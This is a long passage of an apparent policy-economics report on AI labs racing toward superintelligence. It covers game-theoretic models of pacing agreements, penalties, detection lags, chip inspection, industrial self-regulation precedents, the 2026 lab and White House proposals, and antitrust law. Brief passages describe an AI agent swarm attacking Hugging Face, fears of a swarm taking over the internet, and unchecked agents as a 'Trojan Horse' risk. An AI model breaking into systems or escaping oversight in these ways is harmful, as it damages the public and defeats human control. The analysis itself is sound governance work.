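In the model, whose numbers are illustrative, five times as much safety compute makes the labs learn about safety only 1.6 times as fast, because half the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. As the labs learn more, another month of delay removes less danger, so they have less reason to wait. With the safety share at 25 percent, they put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers. This is possible only because the labs in the model earn no income from customers during the takeoff.

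In Gan's results, making safety research 1.5 times as productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent if labs kept the same pace. But racing labs respond by speeding up, so the probability falls only to 59 percent, and a third of the improvement is lost.

The 25 percent floor still lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, slightly more than the 18-point reduction when one lab alone slows to the jointly best pace. A charge that made each lab pay for the danger its research adds to the others would do more, lowering the risk to 33 percent, because a lab could reduce the charge by slowing down. But to set that charge, the government would have to measure the risk, which is what makes an AI risk tax so difficult, whereas a floor only requires inspectors to check how the labs use their compute.

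## Designing and enforcing an agreement for a race

A safety floor can work when applied to one lab at a time, but a limit on speed has to bind all the racing labs. Whoever writes that limit has to decide what it restricts, which labs it covers, when it starts, how to check compliance and how to respond to a breach.

### What to limit

Release dates are the easiest thing to limit, since everyone can see when a model comes out. But a lab that had to postpone a release could keep developing better models in private and use them to speed up its own research, so it would lose sales but keep its lead. A rule on release dates also wouldn't prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

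A limit on training runs takes effect earlier. An agreement could ban runs that use more than a certain amount of computing, or require permission for them. The limit would have to come down over time, because better methods let a lab build an equally capable model with less computing. Inspectors would also have to watch for labs that split one large run into several smaller ones.

The common rule in Gan's takeoff model limits the share of compute that each lab puts into capability research. This comes closest to limiting speed, because it covers experiments as well as final training runs. It is also the hardest limit to check because, as Gan notes, a lab uses the same chips for serving customers, capability research and safety research. An inspector who sees that a data center is busy still has to find out how much of its compute goes to capability research.

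The best limit also depends on whether the agreement covers foreign rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies the takeoff model to two countries, one six months behind the other. If both race, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. A rule that limits the leading country's capability research to 5 percent of its compute and gives 25 percent to safety lowers this to 41 percent, even though the other country keeps racing. A ceiling on monthly risk raises the probability from 80 to 97 percent, and a rule that makes researchers work with an older model raises it to 87 percent, although both rules make the leader's own program safer.

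Those two rules do harm because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, but in Gan's model that can backfire if the follower is free to race.

### Who must take part

Gan also uses the three-lab model to test what one lab can achieve by holding back alone. Suppose Lab 1 cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the share that the common rule would set. Its rivals cut their shares only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if the same limit bound all three labs. One lab's restraint achieves about 27 percent of the risk reduction of the common rule. If Lab 1 alone adopts a milder limit of 10 percent, it achieves 30 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if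 it bound all three.

The rivals slow down a little because Lab 1 has almost dropped out of the race. Each rival is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain by hurrying. This response depends on a large prize. If the prize is worth less than three times each lab's ordinary business, rivals speed up in response to a small act of restraint.

An agreement should cover every lab with a real chance of winning. In Gan's contest, a lab a year behind two evenly matched rivals still wins 17 percent of the time, and an outsider's chances improve as the agreement's members slow down. The agreement needs a test for adding new members, such as the amount of compute a lab controls, so that a distant competitor can't catch up by staying out.

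The same problem arises between countries. In the two-country model, if the leader cut its research share to 0.06 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. The best constant share that keeps the leader ahead is 2.5 percent, which leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance would be 27 percent if both countries paused for a year and 7 percent if they paused for two.

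These figures hold if the danger ends for everyone once one country completes the takeoff. If the follower's program also stayed dangerous until it was complete, a two-year pause would leave the probability at 79 percent.

### Starting together

A lab that holds back first can lose customers while it waits for the others to follow. A conditional commitment avoids this. Each lab promises to hold back starting on a set date, but only if every other lab on a list has made the same promise by then.

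In the race case of the opening example, a lab that signs a conditional commitment makes $100 million if its rival refuses to sign, the same as if it had never signed. If the rival also signs and both keep the commitment, the lab makes $120 million. Signing can leave the lab worse off only if the rival cheats.

Askell and colleagues use "exposure" to mean what a lab could lose by cooperating when its rival doesn't. They think five conditions make cooperation more likely: low exposure, trust, large gains if everyone cooperates, large losses if nobody does, and little advantage in defecting while others cooperate. A conditional start lowers exposure but doesn't change the advantage of defecting, because either lab can still make $140 million by releasing early once both have begun to wait.

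Waiting in short steps can limit the damage from cheating. If the two labs waited two weeks at a time and checked on each other before continuing, a lab whose rival cheated would lose roughly a sixth of what it could lose over three months.

If an agreement takes effect only once every lab has signed, any lab can block it. A lab that expects to win the race might refuse to sign, and a weak one might demand something in return for its signature. The agreement could instead take effect once labs with, say, 90 percent of the industry's most advanced compute had signed, but those labs would face competition from the labs that hadn't until a law bound everyone.

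### Making a breach unprofitable

Suppose a lab would gain *G* by secretly breaking the agreement. The others catch it with probability *q*, and a lab that they catch pays a penalty *F*. The expected penalty is *q* · *F*, so breaking the agreement doesn't pay if

*q* · *F* > *G*.

The penalty must therefore be larger than *G*/*q*.

Gan's contest gives an illustrative value for *G*. A month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 1.08, and six months' lead multiplies them by about 1.57. Three level labs each have a one-in-three chance of the prize. If one of them secretly gains six months on the others, its chance rises to

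1.57 / (1.57 + 1 + 1) = 44 percent.

That is an increase of about 10.6 percentage points. With an assumed prize of $500 billion, the hidden lead is worth about $53 billion. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, the penalty would have to exceed about $106 billion to deter a lab from hiding its lead.

| Hidden lead | Chance of the prize | Gain from the lead | Penalty needed at 90% detection | At 50% detection | At 10% detection |
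|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 month | 35% | 8 | 9 | 17 | 84 |
| 3 months | 39% | 26 | 29 | 52 | 259 |
| 6 months | 44% | 53 | 59 | 106 | 531 |
| 12 months | 55% | 109 | 121 | 218 | 1,091 |

*Illustrative figures, in billions of dollars except for the percentages, calculated from Gan's contest formula and a $500 billion prize.*

The calculation omits the income that a faster lab receives sooner and the extra danger it creates for itself, but it still shows why fines alone are a weak deterrent in a race. These penalties are far larger than any fine in current AI laws, and a lab worth $100 billion could not pay $106 billion. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of catching a six-month lead, the penalty would have to exceed the whole prize.

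A sanction that takes away the lead can work better. Suppose that a lab caught with a hidden lead must stop its research until its rivals have caught up. It then gains from cheating only if nobody notices, and the fine needs to outweigh only that possibility:

*q* · *F* > (1 − *q*) · *G*.

For the six-month lead, the necessary fine falls from $106 billion to $53 billion at a 50 percent chance of detection, and from $59 billion to about $6 billion at 90 percent.

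A longer stop could replace the fine. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, a lab has as much to lose as to gain from cheating when the sanction would leave it about seven months behind. A lab that was six months ahead would have to stop for about 13 months to fall that far back. The same stop would deter cheating whether the prize was worth $50 billion or $5 trillion, which is useful because nobody knows what it is worth. It would also deter a lab that could not afford a fine.

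The sanction must stop the offending lab's research before anyone wins the race. A regulator can block the use of a model, but the researchers will still know what they learned while building it. An agreement could instead require the lab to share its secret findings with its rivals, which would remove its lead faster but also spread whatever made the research dangerous.

Labs could also punish a breach themselves, without a regulator, by going back to racing. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, two firms promise to pace as long as both do so, and to race forever once either breaks the promise. This threat can sustain permanent pacing if each firm is always at least as well off when both pace as when both race. The result assumes that the risk is not so high that a firm would slow down even against a racing rival. The threat is easy to set up, but carrying it out would also hurt the firm that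 kept its promise. In the earlier example with a 12 percent yearly risk of disaster, that firm would lose about a quarter of its value, and more if the other had built up a lead.

### Sanctions or reassurance

Whether an agreement needs penalties depends on the game the labs are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement with inspections but no penalties would fail, because each lab gains by building even if its rival pauses. In a stag hunt, each lab mainly needs assurance that the others are pausing.

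The next table uses the earlier example of two developers who value winning at 10, losing at −10 and doom at −90. It adds an expected penalty for building, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

| Expected penalty | At a 5% risk of doom (a prisoner's dilemma without penalties) | At a 12% risk of doom (a stag hunt without penalties) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Builds whatever its rival does | Pauses if more than 81% sure that its rival will |
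| 4 | Builds whatever its rival does | Pauses if more than 44% sure |
| 7 | Pauses if more than 56% sure | Pauses if more than 17% sure |
| 10 | Pauses whatever its rival does | Pauses whatever its rival does |

At a 5 percent risk, an expected penalty of 4 is too small to deter a developer, which gains 5 by building while its rival pauses. A penalty of 7 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but the developers still need to trust each other to pause. At a 12 percent risk, they could both pause without a penalty, but even a modest one greatly reduces how much trust they need.

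If a regulator can't tell whether labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, it is safer to assume a prisoner's dilemma and include penalties in the agreement. Penalties take resources to set up, but if the labs turn out to be in a stag hunt, they have little reason to break the agreement and be penalized. If the regulator wrongly assumes a stag hunt and leaves penalties out, every lab will want to break the agreement.

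Reassurance depends on good monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that can permanently stop development. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms can't monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps developing in the hope that the other will stop first.

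### Finding out in time

A lab that breaches the agreement can gain a lead during the detection lag, the time before the others can see the breach and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new technology stays hidden for a fixed period and then goes on sale. Only then does its rival learn of the breach and start racing. The rival can never close the gap, because both firms are now moving at full speed.

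In the earlier example, where safety advances at 60 percent of full speed, a firm that secretly races for a year gains almost five months of full-speed progress on a rival that keeps to that pace. How long cheating can go undetected before the agreement fails depends on the danger.

| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 8% | None |
| 9% | 8 months |
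| 10% | 16 months |
| 12% | 33 months |
| Above 20% | Any lag |

*Calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula with the growth and discount rates of the earlier example.*

Quick detection matters most when the labs are close to indifferent between pacing and racing. A delay of less than a year in detecting a breach can ruin the agreement if the risk is just high enough for the labs to prefer pacing, but at very high risk a lab keeps to a safe pace even if its rival couldn't detect a breach for years. Racing can also persist whatever the delay, so fast detection makes an agreement possible but doesn't ensure that the labs choose it.

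Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release. They suggest using evaluators who work inside the lab, such as staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. If the agreement lets an evaluator who sees a model during training tell the other labs about it, those labs can learn of the progress within days instead of months.

### Checking the chips

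Inspectors can also check the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that monitored chips don't do forbidden work, that newly made chips go to monitored sites, and that nobody has chips hidden elsewhere.

Inspectors can do the first task by using tamper-proof cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the work a lab declares. If they are still in doubt, they can cut the power. The second task is feasible because few companies make the necessary parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced logic chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

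Hidden chips are the main weakness in enforcing an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to their corporate owners. Satellites can reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but might miss smaller ones. As developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, they could violate the agreement in an ordinary-looking building.

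Hidden data centers are a more serious problem for a treaty between countries than for an agreement among a few large labs, whose main data centers are easier to identify. With the labs, the harder problem is telling whether a known data center is serving customers or doing forbidden research. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether inspection is technically possible, not the commercial secrets that a lab would have to show its inspectors.

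### Why an agreement gets harder to enforce

An inspection system that is good enough on the first day of a pause may fail later, because the parties keep acquiring chips. Gan models this for two countries, using payoffs chosen for illustration. Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 3.2 if it secretly advances without an effective response. If the other country finds out in time, the race resumes and each gets 1.0. Successful cheating therefore yields 0.7 more than complying, while getting caught in time leaves the cheat with 2.2 less than successful cheating. To deter cheating, the probability of detection in time must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

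Detecting a breach helps only if it happens before the cheating country has caught up. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. Because compute keeps growing, it would need only 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two, even though the gap between the countries' AI systems looks the same throughout. A rule that guarantees detection within ten months would therefore be adequate at first but too slow after a year.

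To keep the detection probability at 32 percent as the time shrinks, the countries have to monitor each other more intensively. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. The agreement could also last 25.5 months if both countries committed to the same amount of safety research, because cooperation would then be safer and worth more to each.

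Labs are often more alike than these two countries, which makes an agreement harder to enforce. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it at the start would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's baseline cost no agreement would be possible. An agreement among labs should therefore increase the frequency of inspections over time, or limit the growth of compute as well as its use.

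A 32 percent detection rate is only enough to make cheating unattractive. A lab or country that cheated anyway, through recklessness or by misjudging the odds, would go undetected 68 percent of the time. If one breach could be catastrophic, inspectors need a much higher detection rate than deterrence requires.

### Self-policing with and without sanctions

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the reputation of chemical companies worldwide. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program of environmental and safety standards for its members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the program to 1989 and describes the free-rider problem behind it. The harm from one company's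 failure to regulate itself often falls on the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged in industries that the public and the government did not trust.

For more than a decade, Responsible Care had no independent certification and no penalties for poor performance. Cunningham (1994) identified its collective action problems in *Policing Pollution*, a report for an Australian research council. The main empirical study is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They asked whether pressure to conform would improve members' behavior, or whether companies would benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work. They found that opportunism could overcome even a powerful institution's pressure to conform, and concluded that self-regulation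 is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox described a sample of 1,500 chemical companies, adjusted for plant size and products. He pointed out that taking part cost little and that nothing enforced the rules. Georgia-Pacific, a member, still considered the program effective. The association later made compliance and audits mandatory, a change Basta called remarkable in a trade magazine.

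American nuclear operators built a stricter system when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. INPO sends experienced staff, including some from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives can see how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the grades in setting premiums.

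INPO can also rely on a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the owner's management, and the company's top executives left.

The comparison supports the enforcement condition, since the program without sanctions had trouble with opportunism and the one with sanctions could force changes. But sanctions may not fully explain the difference, because there were few nuclear operators and government supervision also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Most operators were regional monopolies in INPO's early years, so a plant that closed for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. INPO dealt mainly with a shared hazard, whereas AI labs also compete for a prize, so they would probably need stronger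 sanctions than the nuclear industry did.

### Making the race less intense

A government could also change the contest so that labs have less reason to hurry. The table compares several ways to do this in Gan's three-lab model.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab holds back and two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
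| Only two labs exist, and they race | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs race but share half the prize equally | 8.4% | 49% |
| All labs publish every finding at once | 0.06% | 6% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

*The row on sharing uses Gan's result for a contested prize half as large, with the labs' total stake unchanged.*

With fewer labs, each has fewer rivals to take the prize from and bears more of the danger it creates. A single lab would choose the pace that the common rule sets. But in Polborn's model the danger can be greatest with exactly two competitors, so a merger that reduced three labs to two could increase it. A single lab would still ignore harm to the public, and it would hold a great deal of power.

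Sharing the prize makes winning less important. Suppose the three labs agreed that the winner of the $500 billion prize would split half of it equally among all three. They would then be competing for only the other $250 billion. A hidden six-month lead would be worth $27 billion instead of $53 billion, and the penalty needed to deter it would also fall by half. But the winner would have to pay after it had won. A court can enforce payment out of ordinary profits, but it may not be able to enforce anything against a lab whose AI has given it exceptional power. Some of what labs compete for, such as prestige or influence over how the technology develops, can't be divided.

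In the model, immediate publication works as well as the common rule, without anyone setting a limit on research. If every lab publishes each finding immediately, they all work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead. Each lab's research then moves the whole industry forward and adds to the danger from every lab, so a lab that speeds up exposes its own stake to the full increase in danger. It no longer has a reason to go faster than the labs would choose together.

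Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall short of this. A lab that delays publishing a discovery gains a temporary lead, and a lab that keeps it secret gains a longer one. A publication requirement therefore needs enforcement as much as a limit on compute does, and violations would be harder to detect because a lab can hide an idea more easily than a data center.

A more serious objection is that foreign rivals can read the findings too. In Gan's two-country model, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. Halving how fast those ideas spread would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 to almost 15 months. If the leader used all the extra time for a longer pause, the probability of a global catastrophe would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Publishing everything would instead speed up the follower and shorten the time in which the leader could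 safely slow down. The case for open publication is therefore much stronger if foreign rivals publish as well. Labs could publish safety research more freely, since it lowers the danger from a rival's AI without necessarily making that AI more capable.

### What an agreement among labs can miss

An agreement can end a race and still leave the public poorly protected. In the earlier comparison of benchmarks, two labs acting together would test a model for three months, while the social optimum was four. If the harm to the public were ten times as large, the social optimum would rise to seven months, but the labs would still stop after three because they don't count that harm. Even if both labs complied fully with their agreement, the public would face $300 million of harm that further testing could have prevented at a worthwhile cost.

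The agreement might also limit the wrong activity. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes companies that put AI agents to work without checking what they do, because checking takes scarce human time. The companies keep the gains while everyone bears the hidden risks, which the paper calls a "Trojan Horse" externality. A limit on capability research would not address this externality and could make it worse. In Gan's model, labs shift the compute they take from research to serving customers, so the limit would leave them with more capacity to run the agents they already have.

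A regulator that diagnosed only a race might see every lab keeping to the agreed pace and conclude that the labs were now investing enough in safety. It would have to measure harm outside the labs to find the remaining problem, then add a charge or a safety floor that covers that harm. Enforcement also affects outsiders. If the labs' only sanction is to start racing again, the public bears much of the danger from a punishment meant for one lab.

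## Judging the agreements and proposals of 2026

Between July and September 2026, three texts proposed ways to make AI labs more careful. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps in an essay on September 12, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The table compares the texts on five questions and lists Amodei's steps separately because they differ so much.

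| Text | Which cause does it address? | Whom does it bind? | What does it limit? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Race | Nobody | Nothing by itself | Nobody | Nothing |
| Amodei: embedded evaluators | Either, by making promises checkable | Anthropic, and OpenAI by a later pledge | Nothing directly | Outsiders working inside the lab | Reputation |
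| Amodei: democratic coordination | Race between labs | Labs in democratic countries, once they agree | The rate of progress | The embedded evaluators | Not settled |
| Amodei: global coordination | Race between countries | Governments, once they agree | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| White House Accord | Mainly external cost | Six companies, morally but not legally | Nothing about speed | An auditor that each company chooses | Reputation, and possibly action for breaking a public promise |

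### Pressure from employees

A letter from employees can't commit their employers to anything, so a lab that ignores it isn't breaking a promise. The letter can still matter if the signers are willing to leave, or if it affects where others choose to work. In the race version of the opening example, each lab gains $20 million by releasing early, whatever its rival does. If releasing early drove away staff worth more than $20 million to the lab, it would do better to wait.

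In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic using this kind of pressure on its rivals. When a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and considers it a powerful way to counteract the race to the bottom.

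This pressure probably works best for practices that are cheap and easy to see. In the earlier example of a $500 billion prize, a hidden six-month lead was worth about $53 billion, and a lab is unlikely to give that up to attract recruits. Leading by example also has a drawback. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead helps a company raise others' standards but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one toward better safety practices and the other toward superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate, so in his view the first race doesn't justify the second.

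### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), rests mostly on the race diagnosis. He warns that commercial pressure can drive labs into a race to the bottom and so increase the danger. He argues for acting now because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face showed how a swarm of agents can go wrong. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

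Most of that damage would be an external cost, but none of the three steps would make a lab pay for it. Amodei instead wants to slow the improvement of AI models without halting it. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it for safety work. He also argues that coordination would let labs slow down without losing their commercial advantage, which is the main reason to want a common rule in a race.

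**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders with ongoing access to a lab, much like an employee's. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they can check compliance "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic committed to this step alone and had begun working with evaluators by November. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

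In a stag hunt, evaluators could get a lab to pause by reassuring it that its rival will pause too, though they don't slow a lab down by themselves. In the earlier example with a 12 percent risk of doom, a developer pauses only if it is more than 81 percent sure that its rival will too, so a report that raised its confidence from 70 to 90 percent would lead it to pause. At a 5 percent risk, the developer would build even if a perfectly reliable report showed that its rival would pause. The rival must also see the report, because informing only the lab's own managers doesn't build trust between labs.

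Evaluators could help with an external cost as well. Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, and five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source. An evaluator inside OpenAI with a duty to report incidents might have shortened that delay, and victims can more easily recover their losses when they know who caused them.

The value of this step depends on how independent the evaluators are. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a public authority, while a lab can choose its evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that some of the evaluators he favors have ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work. If the fee is close to that, the evaluator has a strong reason not to upset its client. A regulator could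 reduce the conflict by choosing the evaluator and billing the lab.

**Democratic coordination** is the step that would act on the race directly. Frontier labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight gives a checkpoint as an example. If a model could break into software on its own at a certain rate, the lab would have to show that the model passed specified safety tests before developing it further. Labs might also limit their training compute, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

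A checkpoint holds back only labs that haven't passed its tests, so it rewards faster progress on safety, but a lab that passes can race on to the next checkpoint. A compute limit restrains every lab until the limit changes, but it gives safer labs no extra freedom.

Even the people who endorsed pacing may not have meant the same thing by it. According to Outlook India, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would limit releases but leave labs free to keep racing in private.

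**Global coordination** would involve authoritarian governments, above all China. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in September American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but that it was not yet working in mid-November. Such a channel could keep an accident from turning into a security crisis, but neither country could use it to monitor how fast the other was developing AI, which an agreement on speed would require.

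Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China. In Gan's two-country model, anything that makes the follower take longer to catch up gives the leader more time to slow down safely. But this policy could make an agreement harder to reach. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft and smuggling. When asked about it, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

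### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the one-page Accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team must check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent auditor also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement.

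Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several people who attended the meeting but didn't sign, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder. The missing signatures matter less than they would for a limit on how fast labs develop AI, because OpenAI's controls still protect the public from OpenAI's models even if Microsoft has no auditors.

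The Accord treats safety as a duty that each company owes to its customers and the public, which fits the external-cost diagnosis. But under that diagnosis, a lab ignores harm to outsiders because it has too little reason to prevent it, and the Accord adds no charge, liability or fine. It also doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a lab with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

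Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the agreement as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is currently no common auditor or testing method. Two labs could therefore both report successful audits after very different tests. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, which might fix this in time.

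### Does the Accord change the race?

Gan argues that giving a lab an auditor doesn't remove its incentive to race. In the takeoff model, a lab that finishes a month sooner gains 2.75 percent of what it has at stake, whether or not it has an auditor, so racing labs keep putting half their compute into capability research.

Adding a voluntary promise about speed wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose all three labs had slowed to the pace of the common rule. If one of them then sped up enough to finish a month earlier, it would lose only about 0.08 percent of its stake to the extra danger and would still gain 2.75 percent. Each lab would have a strong reason to break its promise, even though all three would be better off if they all kept theirs.

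Audits can make a catastrophe less likely by improving safety work, even though racing labs respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, if audits made safety research twice as productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 44 percent, including the effect of the labs speeding up.

A drop that large would be a major achievement, so an agreement can be worth having even if it leaves the race as it is. It is still unclear whether audits could improve safety research that much. Gan's model doesn't include the work of auditors and boards, so it doesn't show whether they could.

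Gan may also underrate how much audits could build trust. Each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps to it, so it can't respond to news about a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do respond, and seeing each other's progress helps them sustain pacing. The Accord as written would provide little of this benefit, because the auditors report to the company's own board and the results need not be public. Labs could change that by agreeing at their regular meetings to share some findings.

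*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favorable to the Accord. It points out that auditors may find a flaw before it hurts anyone. Letting each lab choose its own auditor also avoids the delays and rigidity of government licensing. And because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish a company that broke them.

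Cato adds that audits could help the public and the courts tell recklessness from a true accident. This would matter most if labs underinvest because of an external cost. In the one-lab model, suppose audit records let victims of a $1,000 billion accident recover 10 percent of their losses instead of 5, and the lab could pay that much. The lab would raise its safety spending from $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion, and expected harm would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion. The audits would have this effect even though the Accord itself contains no penalty.

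These benefits depend on what the labs promised and what the auditors write down. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to have "robust" controls. A lab that feared lawsuits might also prefer an auditor who kept brief records. Cato itself complains that the Accord doesn't explain when the government may step in, and doubts that voluntary rules can govern AI in the long term.

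The Accord compares well with the early years of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, because it includes an outside check from the start. But like that program in its early years, it has no penalties for poor performance. It says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which could add penalties. Gan notes that such a law would still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

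### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

A lab can hire an auditor on its own, but rival labs that agree to slow down may break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without asking whether they did any harm. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the damage.

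Holland & Knight explains that the first group includes agreements among competitors to restrict output, and that a court might put a pacing agreement in this group. Under such an agreement, the labs would be limiting how fast they supply better products. If a court decided that the agreement's only purpose was to restrict output, a safety justification would probably not make it legal.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar justification in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, which is a race-to-the-bottom argument. The Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress.

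Courts have reason to be suspicious, because a cartel and an agreement to end a race both raise their members' profits. But a cartel profits at its customers' expense even if nothing becomes safer, whereas labs that end a race profit by avoiding accident losses. In the race case of the opening example, each lab that waits loses $30 million in sales but avoids $50 million in accident losses, for a gain of $20 million. If the testing prevented no accidents, waiting would cost each lab $30 million and neither would want the agreement.

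A court could therefore ask whether the labs would still want to slow down together if the delay did nothing for safety. This would be harder to answer in practice than in the example, because a joint slowdown also saves the labs research costs and lets them sell their current models for longer. They might profit from it even if it didn't reduce accidents.

A slowdown also might not reduce output. In Gan's model, labs under a common rule move compute from research to serving customers. Customers could therefore use AI more at any level of capability, although they would wait longer for better models. The model contains no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall. Gan does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

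Existing law gives labs some antitrust protection when they cooperate. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to bodies that set standards. A research venture that notifies the government within 90 days of signing its agreement is liable only for actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. But the act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture. It could therefore cover a joint safety laboratory, but probably not a limit on each lab's own capability research.

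The legally safest agreements do the least to slow a race. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. The second is easier to defend in court, but it leaves every lab free to go as fast as before. Shared safety tests fall between the two. They could count as an ordinary product standard, but a test that no current model can pass would work as a ban on further development.

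On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, plaintiffs filed an antitrust class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI). A claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires proof that competitors made an agreement. Companies do not violate that section by independently adopting the same policy, and competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that would restrict them all.

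The public record before the suit contains little evidence of an agreement to slow down. Altman had promised to accept evaluators, who do not restrict output, and Musk had said that research was unlikely to slow. Private messages between the companies could provide more. Even a weak suit could discourage cooperation, because a lab that discusses its development schedule with a rival creates evidence that a later plaintiff might use.

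### Who wants a waiver, and why

Amodei suggests "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" to help with this problem, in a footnote to his September essay quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight. The firm considers existing protection incomplete and thinks Congress may need to create a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which companies can cooperate without being sued.

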